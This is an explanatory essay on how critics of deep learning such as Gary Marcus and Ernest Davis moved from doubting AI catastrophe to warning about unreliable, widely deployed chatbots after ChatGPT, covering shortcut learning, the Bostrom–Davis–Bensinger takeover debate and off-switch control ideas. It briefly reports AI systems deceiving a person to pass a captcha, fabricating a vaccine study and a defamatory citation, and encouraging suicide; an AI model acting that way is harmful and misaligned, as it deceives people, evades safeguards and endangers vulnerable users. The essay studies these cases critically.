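# How critics of deep learning came to warn about unreliable AI after ChatGPT

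## Who were the deep-learning skeptics, and what did they doubt?

Deep learning is the method behind today's leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Engineers build a neural network, a program made of many layers of simple numerical units, and train it on large amounts of data until it gives the right answers. The method became dominant in the years after 2012, and over the following decade some scientists argued that it was shallower than its results suggested. Several of them thought, partly for that reason, that fears of an AI catastrophe were premature. After the San Francisco company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, some of the same people began to warn that a shallow technology in very wide use was itself dangerous. The most visible of them, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, was still making that case in October 2026, when *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless'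 technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026) reported his call for more regulation.

### How a network learns, and what it may learn instead

A network that sorts photographs receives each picture as a grid of numbers. Every unit in the first layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes the total on. Later layers do the same with the output of the layers below them, and the last layer produces a score for each possible label. At first the weights are random and the scores are useless. During training, the program compares the scores with the label a person gave the picture, works out how much each weight contributed to the error (a calculation called backpropagation), and shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It makes millions of these corrections. ImageNet, a standard collection of training images, lists more than 14 million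 images with hand-written annotations, according to The MIT Press Reader's *DeepDream*.

A large language model (LLM) learns from text in much the same way. The network guesses the next word of a passage, and the passage supplies the right answer, so nobody has to label anything. After enough text, an LLM can continue almost any passage fluently. But this training favours likely continuations, which can be false. A hallucination is a fluent statement by an AI system that is false or has no source.

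The training procedure doesn't specify which features of the data a network should use, so the network can use any that separate the labels. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues demonstrated this in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) by training a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its performance fell to random guessing when the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, because it had relied on position. It could also have separated the training pictures by shape, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A test with the same layout could not have shown which of these rules the network had learned.

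Geirhos and his co-authors call such a rule a shortcut. It works on data like the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. Shortcuts are easy to miss because researchers typically shuffle one collection of data, train on part of it and test on the rest, so any coincidence found throughout the collection also appears in the test. One network detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from hospitals outside its training data. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease is more common among patients at some hospitals than at others.

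It is less clear how much this counts against deep learning itself. Geirhos and colleagues doubted that bigger datasets would remove the problem, but they also noted that a network of a different design could not have taken the position shortcut, and that animals take shortcuts too. Rats that seemed to be navigating a maze by colour turned out to be smelling the paint. So a network can score highly without grasping the task, but this does not prove that every network would fail to grasp it.

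### The animals and the blurred backgrounds

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gave a well-known example in her 2019 book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*. The Christian Science Monitor's *Fears about robot overlords are (perhaps) premature* retells how a graduate student trained a network to classify photographs by whether they contained an animal, then found that it was detecting blurred backgrounds. The original account is in a dissertation that Mitchell supervised.

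Landecker (2014), in *Interpretable Machine Learning and Sparse Coding for Computer Vision*, used a collection of 1,200 photographs, half of which showed an animal. His network classified about 78 percent of the test pictures correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Earlier researchers had obtained a similar score on the same collection, which was comparable to the score of people who see each picture very briefly. They had taken this as evidence that this type of network resembles the visual cortex.

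Landecker wanted to know what the network's answers depended on. He devised a method that starts with the network's confidence in an answer and divides it among the units of the top layer according to how much each contributed. The method then divides each unit's share among the units that feed it, and continues down to individual pixels. When he coloured the pixels by their share, he found that the animal had contributed most in some photographs and the background in others. He looked at the collection again and noticed that many of the animal pictures had blurry backgrounds, while the pictures without animals tended to be sharp throughout. Professional photographers had taken all the pictures, and they often focus on an animal and let the rest blur.

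A network that treats blur as a sign of an animal will therefore score well in both training and the test, since the test pictures come from the same photographers. It would probably do worse on a phone snapshot of a cow with everything in focus. Landecker did not test this, though, and in his results the network relied on the background in some cases and on the animal in others, so the popular version is too strong. In a companion experiment on telling chairs from Dalmatians, the network was right 94 percent of the time, and Landecker judged by eye that 5 of 60 answers were correct mainly because of the background.

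*The New Associationism* (2026), a paper on what deep learning can teach about human learning, uses the term for many-layered networks trained with backpropagation, and Landecker's network was not one. Its lowest layer consisted of fixed edge detectors, and only the classifier at the top learned from the labels. The example still illustrates the skeptics' point, because the misleading pattern was in the photographs, and any system that learns whatever separates the labels can learn it.

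### The skeptics

Marcus came to AI from the study of how children learn language. He was a professor of psychology at New York University when Uber bought his start-up, Geometric Intelligence, and had him launch Uber's AI laboratory (Joyner, 2017, *NYU's Gary Marcus is an Artificial Intelligence Contrarian*). His main technical objection predates the deep-learning boom. In an interview with Hoffmann, *'Not on the Best Path'*, he described a 1998 test in which he trained small networks simply to repeat binary numbers, using only even numbers as examples. The networks repeated some new even numbers correctly but failed systematically on odd ones. Even numbers in binary always end in 0, so none of the training examples had a 1 in the last place. Marcus concluded that such networks interpolate well between familiar examples but extrapolate badly beyond them.

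Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, works on commonsense reasoning, which relies on everyday knowledge that people rarely need to spell out. He wrote the 2019 book *Rebooting AI* with Marcus and joined him in testing early LLMs.

Mitchell is a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems, and studies abstraction and analogy. Her criticism is milder than Marcus's. In Quanta Magazine's *Melanie Mitchell Takes AI Research Back to Its Roots*, she acknowledges deep learning's powerful accomplishments but asks for more exchange with the science of living brains.

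Grady Booch is a software engineer at IBM, known for helping create the Unified Modeling Language, a standard notation for diagramming software. He judged AI from the perspective of someone who builds large systems, and thought human-level machines were a long way off.

Oren Etzioni was the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. He used machine learning in his own research and was not opposed to it, but he called common sense "the dark matter of artificial intelligence" (quoted in Mitchell, 2021, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*).

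Yann LeCun fits the group least well, because he helped to build deep learning. He shared the 2018 Turing Award for that work with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and he set up Facebook's AI research laboratory. He doubts LLMs in particular, and argues that a system trained to predict text will not reach general intelligence because text contains too little information about how the physical world works. He proposes a different kind of neural network, whereas Marcus wants to add something that is not a neural network.

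### Three claims that often run together

People outside the debate tend to hear one message from all six skeptics, which combines three separate claims: that deep learning lacks understanding, that general intelligence is far off, and that AI is not dangerous.

Mitchell held that learning something in the human sense means being able to use it in a different context, and she argued that deep networks often could not. The evidence about shortcuts bears directly on her argument. The claim that deep learning lacks understanding is about existing systems, and Mitchell left open whether more layers and more data would supply that understanding or whether something more fundamental was missing.

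The claim that general intelligence is far off is a forecast. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds them. Mitchell reports that in surveys of AI researchers from 2016 and 2018, the median respondent gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by some date between 2040 and 2060. She thought such forecasts relied on what the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called the first-step fallacy, the mistake of assuming that every success on a narrow task is a step towards general intelligence. His brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. Still, someone could accept all the evidence that networks rely on shortcuts and expect AGI soon, because they think larger networks or one new idea would fix the problem.

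Neither of these implies that AI is not dangerous unless one also assumes, roughly, that a machine must understand the world to do great harm in it. Some of the skeptics relied on that assumption when they discussed superintelligence before 2022. Marcus had rejected it for everyday harms a year before ChatGPT, when he said in a Carnegie Council podcast interview, *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning* (2021), that the technology's inadequacies were already causing social problems.

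The confusion continued after ChatGPT arrived. In December 2024 the technology journalist Casey Newton divided opinion into two camps, one that thinks AI is real and dangerous and one that thinks it is fake, and blamed Marcus for inspiring the second. Riley (2024), in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, replied that Newton was wrong about both who the skeptics are and what they believe. Newton's scheme certainly has no place for someone who thinks AI is dangerous because it is unreliable.

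### "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall"

In the months before ChatGPT, Marcus stated his position most fully in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, an essay published in the magazine Nautilus in March 2022. It begins with Hinton telling a conference in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously do better within five years. Marcus wrote that by 2022 deep learning had not replaced a single radiologist.

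He argued that deep learning recognises patterns and works best where a rough answer is good enough. His phone could find an old photograph of a rabbit, and missing one would have done no harm. But in medicine or driving, a single error can kill, and errors are most common in unusual situations. He described a Tesla in self-driving mode that recognised neither a person in the middle of the road nor the stop sign the person was holding, so the driver had to take over.

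He found the same weakness in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 LLM. He and Davis gave it a story in which a thirsty person with a bad cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, and asked it to continue. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks the mixture and dies. Another team, considering the model as a counsellor, found that it encouraged a simulated patient to commit suicide.

OpenAI's researchers had reason to think that larger models would perform better. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and his collaborators there found that language models improved predictably as they grew and trained on more data, a pattern known as scaling laws. Marcus replied that these laws described how well a model predicts words, which is different from comprehension, and that they were observations that might stop holding, as the long trend toward denser computer chips had begun to do. He cited work from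 DeepMind and Google in which larger models became more fluent but not more trustworthy.

He wanted a hybrid of neural networks and symbol manipulation, the older style of AI in which a program applies explicit rules to symbols. A rule such as *x* = *y* + 2 holds for every value of *y*, including values nobody has tried, and his 1998 networks could not generalize in this way. His main evidence was a 2021 contest in NetHack, a computer game that generates a new dungeon each time, where a purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entries by a score of 3 to 1. He also counted AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, and AlphaFold2, its program for predicting protein structures, as hybrids. That makes his thesis harder to refute than the title suggests, since a neural network that succeeds with some rule-based help counts in its favour.

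Marcus later told Hoffmann that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to AGI. He stood by its concerns in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*. AI capabilities have since grown far beyond what the essay led readers to expect.

### The release of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT for free on November 30, 2022. It ran on a descendant of GPT-3, which had made headlines but was used mainly by developers and researchers. ChatGPT answered questions in a chat window and required no technical skill. It had a million users within five days, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated that 100 million people used it in January 2023.

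With ChatGPT, the public was now using the kind of system whose errors Marcus and Davis had been collecting. It was more helpful than GPT-3, but it still hallucinated, and it sounded just as confident when it was wrong. Previously, the people who saw LLMs invent facts had mostly been looking for such errors. Now a student with an essay due or a patient with a question about a drug could be given an invented fact and might have no reason to check it.

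## What did they say about AI's dangers before ChatGPT?

The skeptics agreed more about the limits of deep learning than about its dangers. Before November 2022, most of them rejected takeover risk, the risk that AI systems escape human control and seize power or cause extinction. Grady Booch largely dismissed it, Ernest Davis dismissed it only in part, and Gary Marcus was much more dismissive in 2019 than in 2014. Several skeptics also warned about criminals, weapons, and people relying on programs that don't understand what they are doing.

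### Davis's review of *Superintelligence*

Much of the debate was about *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that AI would very likely match human intelligence eventually and surpass it soon afterwards, perhaps within hours. Such a machine could be dangerous without being malicious. If its only goal was to make paperclips, it would seize every resource it could, including those people need, to make more paperclips. An order to make exactly one million would not help, since the machine could go on consuming resources to check that it had counted correctly.

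Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, called Bostrom's opening chapters the best survey he had seen of the possible routes to superhuman intelligence, but he thought the chapters on danger had serious flaws.

Davis doubted that a large gain in intelligence brings a large gain in power. Bostrom had pointed out that a fairly small increase in brain size gave humans spectacular power over the physical world. Davis answered that a much larger increase before humans appeared had brought no such power. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to compare to us as we compare to mice, but Davis asked whether it might be more like an elephant compared to a mouse. He was also unimpressed by speed, because a computer can do everything that one ten times as fast can do, given ten times as long.

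He also thought that people could keep control by fairly simple means. Builders could put a device inside a robot, out of its reach, that cuts the power or sets off a small grenade when it receives a signal. The programs that run the power grid or nuclear weapons, he thought, should be conventional software whose behaviour engineers understand very well.

Bostrom considered it extremely difficult to give a machine good values, but Davis thought that understanding ordinary human ethics was "one of the easier problems facing AI". He argued that a superintelligence could manipulate people, as Bostrom feared, only if it knew what they considered right and wrong, and he saw no technical reason why a machine that knew these standards could not also follow them. He proposed choosing a group of admirable people who are dead, so that the machine could not manipulate their preferences, and telling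 it to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. Davis acknowledged that the instruction would be useless until a machine understood a great deal about people. He offered it only as a minimum standard, enough to rule out extermination and slavery.

In his 2014 review, Davis did call general AI "potentially dangerous", and wrote that one might reasonably argue against building anything close to human intelligence, because something can always go wrong. He had no objection to rules that would stop AI research far short of that point, modeled on the Asilomar guidelines that biologists had drawn up for genetic engineering. But he added that such rules would not need to affect anyone's research in the foreseeable future.

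### Bensinger's reply

Rob Bensinger answered Davis in February 2015 in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on takeover risk. He called the review one of the more substantive critiques of the institute's assumptions, but complained that Davis had exaggerated Bostrom's claims. Bostrom never wrote that intelligence makes a machine omnipotent, and humans have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees without being omnipotent.

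Bensinger thought that Davis had badly underrated speed. Transistors switch more than a million times faster than neurons fire. If a group of AI scientists differed from human scientists only in thinking a million times faster, they would do about 115 years of thinking in an hour and about 2,700 years in a day. Bostrom was worried about time savings on that scale. Bensinger conceded in a note that thinking is only part of science. If a discovery requires a particle accelerator, somebody has to build it, and that could give people time to watch what the AI is doing.

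On ethics, he replied that a machine could understand human morality without adopting it, just as a person can understand a stranger's motives without sharing them. He also saw a timing problem in Davis's proposal. If programmers write the instruction before the machine is intelligent, they have to define terms like "preferences" in code themselves, and may get them wrong. If they wait until the machine is intelligent enough to interpret the instruction, it already has some goals, and they need a reason to trust its interpretation.

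Bensinger's argument about ethics is stronger than Davis's. Davis's own example of a master manipulator weakens his case, because a swindler knows his victims' moral standards well and uses that knowledge to rob them. Their arguments about power are more evenly matched. Bensinger showed that a fast machine could think a great deal, but not that it could defeat people who control the electricity. In 2014 and 2015 neither man could observe a machine of the relevant kind, so both had to argue from animals, arithmetic and imagined cases.

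### Less than one in a hundred

In August 2019, Davis spoke to Robert Long for a project collecting arguments from people relatively optimistic about advanced AI. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis* (2019), Long asked how likely advanced AI was to pose a significant risk if nobody made a special effort to prevent it. Davis put the probability that autonomous AI would be one of our major problems within the next two hundred years at "less than one in a hundred". But he said the probability that people would use AI destructively and cause serious harm was "fairly large".

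Davis's first estimate is bolder than it may look, because being "one of our major problems" is a much lower bar than extinction and two centuries is a long time. He said he would be surprised if AI matched people across the board within 50 years, but he gave no figure for the following 150. Suppose he thought it as likely as not to happen at some point in the two centuries. For the overall chance of a major problem to stay below 1 percent, the chance that autonomous AI becomes one once it exists must then be below about 2 percent. So he must have thought that such a machine would be fairly easy to keep safe, not only that human-level AI was far off.

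The reasons he gave Long fit that reading. He repeated that intelligence is not power, since Neolithic villagers could kill a genius who arrived from 2019, however much he knew. He also repeated that it is not very difficult to design a machine with an off switch it cannot block. He gave more weight to common sense than he had in his review, arguing that any intelligence comparable to a human's would need it, and that a machine that had it would see that turning the world into paperclips is pointless. This argument has the same gap that Bensinger had found in the one about ethics. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips would need some further reason to care that we find this pointless.

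By 2019 Davis allowed two exceptions to his point about the off switch. Turning off a machine that runs the power grid may do too much harm if the grid fails without it. And malicious people might build a machine that nobody can turn off. He added that startling progress towards machines that understand would bring his dates forward and make the safety problem harder.

He thought cybercrime and the poor security of internet-connected devices were far more urgent than superintelligence. An attacker could, for example, take control of every connected car and use them as weapons. He wanted political action on autonomous weapons, and legal thought about how to stop bots from spreading fake news without restricting free speech. Another very large problem, he said, was that AI systems would do the wrong thing through "sheer inadvertence and incompetent design". He recommended assuming that a system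 will fail and building in safety features, as engineers do in other fields.

He was stricter than the people he was criticising on two points. He thought nobody should build cheap robots that can copy themselves, for the same reason nobody should have brought rabbits to Australia. He also thought nobody should build machines that there is any reason to suspect are conscious. He believed AI safety researchers assumed such machines would exist and asked how to design them safely, whereas he wanted research to stay away from them.

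### Mitchell on superintelligence and common sense

In autumn 2019, Melanie Mitchell published an essay in The New York Times responding to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, whose book *Human Compatible* had just appeared. Russell had imagined a superintelligent climate control system that is told to return carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels and decides that the best way is to reduce the human population to zero.

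In *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*, Mitchell doubted that the machine Russell described could exist. It would be better than people at almost everything, including social skills, yet miss something about its orders that any child would grasp. Mitchell thought this combination came from imagining intelligence as a pure quantity that one can add to a computer while the computer keeps its speed and precision. She described human intelligence as a tightly integrated system in which emotions, social judgment and a sense of self can't easily be separated from the rest. A machine with general intelligence would have to develop these too, by growing up in human society, and they would temper how it pursued its goals. She expected this to take "many decades, if not centuries".

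She borrowed an illustration from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who asked in 1979 whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast and answered "perhaps not". Your neurons do something like rapid calculation all the time, but you can't use that calculation to add up a grocery bill. A thinking program might have no better access to the arithmetic circuits it runs on.

Mitchell said openly that she could not prove her view. Her illustration is also weaker than it looks, because a program that is bad at sums can call a calculator and get the answer in a fraction of a second. Today's AI systems do this routinely, and they already combine a broad range of skills with a computer's speed, well before the date she expected. Her argument also covers only machines with fully general intelligence, so the tempering she described would not apply to a system that is very capable in some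 areas and shows little understanding in others.

Mitchell had written about such systems a year earlier in the same newspaper, in a November 2018 essay on what she called the barrier of meaning. She argued that programs that don't grasp meaning fail in ways people do not expect, and that hackers can exploit those failures. She quoted the computer scientist Pedro Domingos's remark that people worry about computers getting too smart and taking over the world, when the real problem is that they are too stupid and have already taken it over. So Mitchell thought that superintelligence was a poor basis for policy and that people were relying too much on the brittle programs they already had.

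### Booch, Etzioni and LeCun

Grady Booch gave the most reassuring account of the six in his 2016 TED talk "Don't fear superintelligent AI". He said that engineers would teach such systems more than program them, and that the systems would learn human values in the process. He argued that a superintelligence would need control over the whole world to be dangerous, that nobody was building machines with such control, and that people could unplug them if all else failed. He thought the fear of superintelligence distracted from the social problems that computing was already causing.

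Bostrom had reported polls in which many AI researchers expected human-level machines within a few decades. Oren Etzioni thought those polls had asked the wrong people, so in 2016 he surveyed 193 established researchers who were fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. He gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought we would achieve it. Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next ten years, 7.5 percent chose ten to 25 years, 67.5 percent chose more than 25 years, and 25 percent chose never. Etzioni published the result in MIT Technology Review, under a headline stating that the experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

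Etzioni's survey doesn't support that headline. He asked when superintelligence would arrive, and a researcher could answer "more than 25 years" and still consider it the greatest danger of the century. The result is good evidence that established researchers in 2016 did not expect superintelligence soon, but not of how dangerous they thought it would be.

Even so, Etzioni supported some regulation of AI. In a New York Times article, "How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence", he argued against treating AI as an existential threat and proposed ways to regulate its use. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, himself a critic of AI alarm, wrote in a September 2017 essay, just after the article appeared, that the proposals were sensible.

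Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in a 2019 Scientific American article that the urge to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence, so a machine would not have it unless somebody built it in. That argument would apply equally to a machine that understood the world perfectly.

### Marcus changes his emphasis

Marcus began closer to Bostrom than to Davis. In a 2012 New Yorker article called "Moral Machines", which *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* quotes and criticises, he suggested that an all-powerful computer with the goal of maximising human pleasure might put everyone on "an intravenous dopamine drip". As in the paperclip scenario, the machine carries out a badly chosen goal to the letter. In *Unknown Unknowns* (2013), he wrote that people tend not to take unclear and distant risks seriously enough.

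Marcus was not sure how bad the danger was. In PBS's *In Conversation With Gary Marcus on Robots and Spike Jonze’s Her*, he said that machines as capable as people might take 50 or 100 years. Asked whether we should fear robots, he said he wasn't sure either way. He saw some reason to think the stories about machines getting out of control were fanciful, but said nobody had proved it, and he wanted investment in safety to begin "sooner rather than later".

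In December 2014, after the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk had warned about AI, Marcus discussed its dangers with the economist Russ Roberts on the podcast EconTalk. "I actually think we should be worried," he said, according to a transcript on the blog Afflictor. He recalled that a couple of years earlier, when he wanted to write about the subject for The New Yorker, his editor had warned him that it would sound like science fiction and damage his reputation as a sober scientist. He had written some of it anyway, but less than he wanted.

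He told Roberts that the more autonomy a machine has, the more dangerous it is, whether or not it becomes intelligent. A coding error in a phone game crashes the phone at worst, but a faulty program with access to the stock market had cost one company a hundred million dollars in a few minutes. Machines could already control trains, and he expected people to give them more and more control. Nobody had a theory of how to regulate this. He assumed that machines would one day be smarter than people, but he did not accept what he understood to be Hawking's view, that the end of humanity would simply follow.

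He made a calmer case in The Wall Street Journal that same month. Electronic Design's *Maybe it is time to fear the robots* (2014) reported that he advised against panic, because computers could land aeroplanes but could not learn a new video game the way a teenager does. Complex Events' *Artificial Intelligence Isn’t a Threat–Yet* summarised his view: he thought Hawking and Musk had a point, but that the threat to human existence was still many decades off. Meanwhile, people were already giving automated systems a great deal of power in share trading, and soon would in driving, without making certain that they could handle it. He wanted more money for program verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that software does what its designers intended, and laws on the use of automated systems in particular risky applications.

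Marcus doubted the technology itself as much as ever. In *Machines Won't Be Thinking Anytime Soon*, Marcus (2015) wrote that 50 years of work had produced hardly more than linear progress towards human-like AI. As evidence, he noted that no machine could write a passing essay for a freshman composition class or pass an eighth-grade science exam. AI systems can now do both. In 2014 and 2015, then, Marcus thought AI was shallow and would stay so for a long time, but was still worth worrying about.

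By 2019, Marcus thought the wrong danger was getting too much attention, whereas five years earlier he had been asking people to take a neglected one more seriously. In Violante's *Forget the Robot Apocalypse, Focus on Building More Useful AI*, an interviewer asked him which risk kept him up at night. He answered that it was the attention people gave to "unlikely scenarios (like robots taking over the world)". He wanted them to think about making AI smart enough to trust with driving a car or caring for an old person.

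### "Trust", in *Rebooting AI*

The book Marcus and Davis published that September has the same emphasis. *Should we be worried about the prospect of AI superintelligence taking over the world?*, notes on the book by the host of its launch event, quotes its best-known lines on the subject. Marcus and Davis wrote that robots of the day struggled to turn doorknobs and that Teslas on Autopilot kept running into parked emergency vehicles. They compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about traffic accidents in the fourteenth century, when good hygiene would have helped a lot more.

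The joke about fourteenth-century traffic accidents makes a point about timing and priorities, but it gives no reason to think that superintelligence would be safe. Traffic accidents were a silly worry then because cars were centuries away, but cars did arrive, and accidents now kill more than a million people a year.

The authors turned to common sense for that, as Davis had done with Long. getAbstract, a service that reviews and summarises books, quotes their question: could anyone build an AI that knows enough about the world to turn all the matter in the universe into paper clips, and is still "utterly clueless about human values"? They expected the answer to be no. But according to the launch host's notes, the book also complained that existing AI can end up with the wrong goals because it takes instructions too literally and misses the intent, which is the paperclip problem on a small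 scale. The two positions are compatible only if a machine that misses the point of its instructions never gets enough power to do great damage, and its power depends partly on what people connect it to.

The chapter "Trust" is about machines of that kind. It calls for good engineering, with fail-safes that laws and industry standards would require, and for machines that have some grasp of human values. It says a robot that makes crème brûlée correctly nine times out of ten is not good enough, because on the tenth attempt it might set fire to the house. Shortform, another summary service, describes the book's central worry as people handing power to unreliable systems that make deadly mistakes no human would make.

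In 2019, Marcus and Davis had already raised most of the points in a warning about unreliable AI. In InfoQ's *Q&A on the Book Rebooting AI*, they expected criminals, terrorists, armies and authoritarian governments to misuse AI, and the public and people in authority to trust it too much. They also pointed to bias, as in Amazon's recruitment program, which persistently marked down women. But their largest concern was that AI's benefits would never arrive, partly because its dangers would frighten people and its failures would discourage them, and partly because researchers were too attached to machine learning to try anything else.

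### The low-risk inference

These statements can be combined into an argument, here called the low-risk inference, that catastrophe from AI is remote because deep learning lacks understanding. None of the six wrote it out in full, and the version below notes who supplied each part.

1. Deep learning on its own does not give a machine an understanding of the world. (Marcus and Davis argued this throughout. Mitchell held it of existing systems, and Etzioni, in his endorsement of *Rebooting AI*, called them "narrow, brittle".)
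2. A machine without such understanding cannot cause a catastrophe. (Marcus and Davis come closest in 2019, with the robots that struggle to turn doorknobs.)
3. Machines that do understand the world are many decades away. (Davis, Mitchell and Marcus. Etzioni's survey concerned superintelligence, which is a higher bar.)
4. When such machines arrive, their common sense or their human values will keep them from pursuing absurd goals, and people will be able to switch them off. (Davis held all of this. Mitchell held the part about common sense, as did Marcus by 2019. Booch relied on teaching the machines values and on unplugging them.)

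Conclusion: catastrophe from AI is remote.

LeCun is not on the list because his argument about the urge to dominate does not rely on the concept of understanding. The others' argument is consistent if "catastrophe" means a takeover. On that reading, they held that existing machines are too limited to seize power, that machines that could are a long way off, and that those machines would be safe when they came.

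If "catastrophe" also includes disasters that people cause with AI, or that result from giving a faulty program too much control, then the argument depends on the second premise, which neither Marcus nor Davis consistently believed. Marcus told Roberts in 2014 that a program becomes more dangerous as people give it more control, citing a trading program with a bug and trains as examples. Davis told Long in 2019 that a very dangerous machine was possible "with very limited intelligence". He explained that a robot that copies itself easily would not have to be clever to be dangerous if it multiplied fast enough.

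## How can an unreliable system be dangerous?

Before 2022, Marcus and Davis had both said that a machine doesn't have to be clever to be dangerous if people give it enough control. After ChatGPT's release, Marcus developed that remark into a general warning.

He published an early version in December 2022, in Scientific American's *AI Platforms like ChatGPT Are Easy to Use but Also Potentially Dangerous*. His diagnosis had not changed: when a likely sentence was false, nothing in ChatGPT as it then stood would catch the mistake. If someone asked why crushed porcelain is good in breast milk, such a system might reply that porcelain helps to balance the milk's nutrients. (Later chatbots can search the web, which catches some of these errors.)

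The emphasis on price and quantity was new. In the original version in his newsletter, *AI's Jurassic Park moment*, Marcus attributed the threat to LLMs being at once unreliable, easy to automate, and almost free to run. Russian troll farms, which post propaganda under false names, had spent more than a million dollars a month during the 2016 American election. By late 2022, a buyer could get a custom-trained LLM to keep for less than half a million dollars. The comparison overstates the LLM's price advantage, because a troll farm also has to run accounts and find readers, whereas a model only writes the text.

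One of Marcus's best examples was Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. It had temporarily banned answers written with ChatGPT because too few of them were correct. Most of the people posting them probably meant no harm, but anyone could produce a plausible answer in seconds, and someone who knew the subject then had to check it. Marcus feared that programmers would stop trusting the site's 30 million questions and answers, and that the site would die.

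### "AI risk ≠ AGI risk"

In March 2023 Geoffrey Hinton said it was "not inconceivable" that AI could wipe out humanity, and Marcus publicly sided with him. This surprised people who knew Marcus as a critic of AI hype, and some speculated about what he now believed. He answered in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* that his beliefs had not changed. He still thought LLMs had little to do with AGI and did not see rapidly self-improving machines as an immediate possibility.

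His near-term worry was "MAI risk", the danger from mediocre AI that is unreliable but widely deployed. By wide deployment he meant both the number of people using a system and its access to the world. The company Adept had just raised $350 million to let LLMs operate practically any software tool, despite their tendency to hallucinate.

Marcus argued that how dangerous a system is depends mainly on its power, which often comes down to access, and less on its intelligence. People of fairly ordinary intelligence have caused all kinds of trouble throughout history. A fool who got hold of the nuclear codes could in principle destroy the world.

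The example is a good argument that a machine can do great harm without understanding the world, but it is less useful as a guide to what will happen. The codes are dangerous because other people have built the missiles and a chain of command that obeys, so the risk depends on who would give a fool the codes. Access also depends partly on ability. People connect a system to important things when it seems to work well, and a capable system may obtain access that nobody meant to give it. Marcus himself cited a case in which skill at deception got a system past a barrier. OpenAI had reported that an LLM tricked a person into solving a captcha, one of the puzzles that websites use to keep programs out.

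Marcus also drew on a report in which Europol, the European Union's police agency, warned that LLMs would make online fraud faster, more convincing and much larger in scale, and could help terrorists gather information. He suggested that terrorism assisted by LLMs, perhaps together with mass propaganda, might lead to nuclear war or the deliberate release of a pathogen worse than Covid-19. He did not describe the steps in between, and he said nobody had any idea how likely this was. His argument that mediocre AI can do serious harm is much stronger than his argument that it could disrupt civilization.

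Dan Brickley, a researcher at Google, asked where AI ranked among the world's dangers. Marcus called the request a red herring, arguing that doctors should work on sepsis even though it kills fewer people than cancer. That is reasonable, but he and Davis had relied on such a ranking when they joked about fourteenth-century traffic accidents.

Marcus did not dismiss the longer-term danger in the essay, where he called LLMs a "dress rehearsal" for future systems that might be even harder to control. People had little control over the AI of 2023, and he thought they should ask what they would do about more capable AI. When Hinton left Google that spring, Marcus noted in *Scientists, Governments, and Corporations Urgently Need to Work Together* that he and Hinton still disagreed about whether neural networks understand the world. But they agreed about misinformation, misuse and the difficulty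 of controlling unpredictable machines, so a person can accept the warning whichever of them is right about understanding.

### Four routes to harm

Marcus's essays and his May 2023 testimony to a Senate subcommittee describe four ways an LLM can hurt people. Some require the system to fail, and others require it to work well.

In the simplest case, a person asks an LLM something they can't judge for themselves, the LLM hallucinates, and they believe the false answer and act on it or pass it on. In the hearing (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*), Marcus described a chatbot that had accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a Washington Post article that did not exist. This kind of harm requires a system that sometimes fails but is right most of the time, because few people would act on a chatbot's answers if they often caught it making errors.

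In propaganda and fraud, by contrast, an operator has the model write as many versions of a text as needed and posts them through fake accounts or websites. Some readers believe the text, and others give up on knowing what is true. Marcus wrote that a model's made-up claims, or hallucinations, are "not an obstacle, but a virtue" for propagandists. He cited Shawn Oakley, an independent researcher who asked ChatGPT to write about vaccines in the style of disinformation. ChatGPT invented a study, which it attributed to a real medical journal, showing that the Covid-19 vaccine worked in only about 2 out of 100 people.

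A propagandist who wants confusion can tolerate errors, but the model is useful to him because its text is cheap and convincing. A swindler who imitates a bank or a relative needs the details to be right, so a more reliable model would serve him better. ChatGPT did what Oakley asked in his test, so at most a safeguard failed. Because this harm depends on the system working well, "mediocre AI" is a poor name for it. Once everyone knows that machines can fabricate evidence, people can also dismiss real evidence as fabricated, and a lawyer had told Marcus that defendants were starting to do so.

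A chatbot can also give bad advice to someone who is already in distress. In early 2023 a Belgian man took his own life after six weeks of intense conversation with a chatbot called Eliza, which ran on a freely available LLM. Marcus had predicted a first death of this kind in August 2022. He criticized the chatbot as incompetent because the man spoke to it about suicide and it did not send him to a person who could help. But he did not hold it wholly responsible. The man was clearly vulnerable beforehand, and Marcus said nobody could fully establish the cause.

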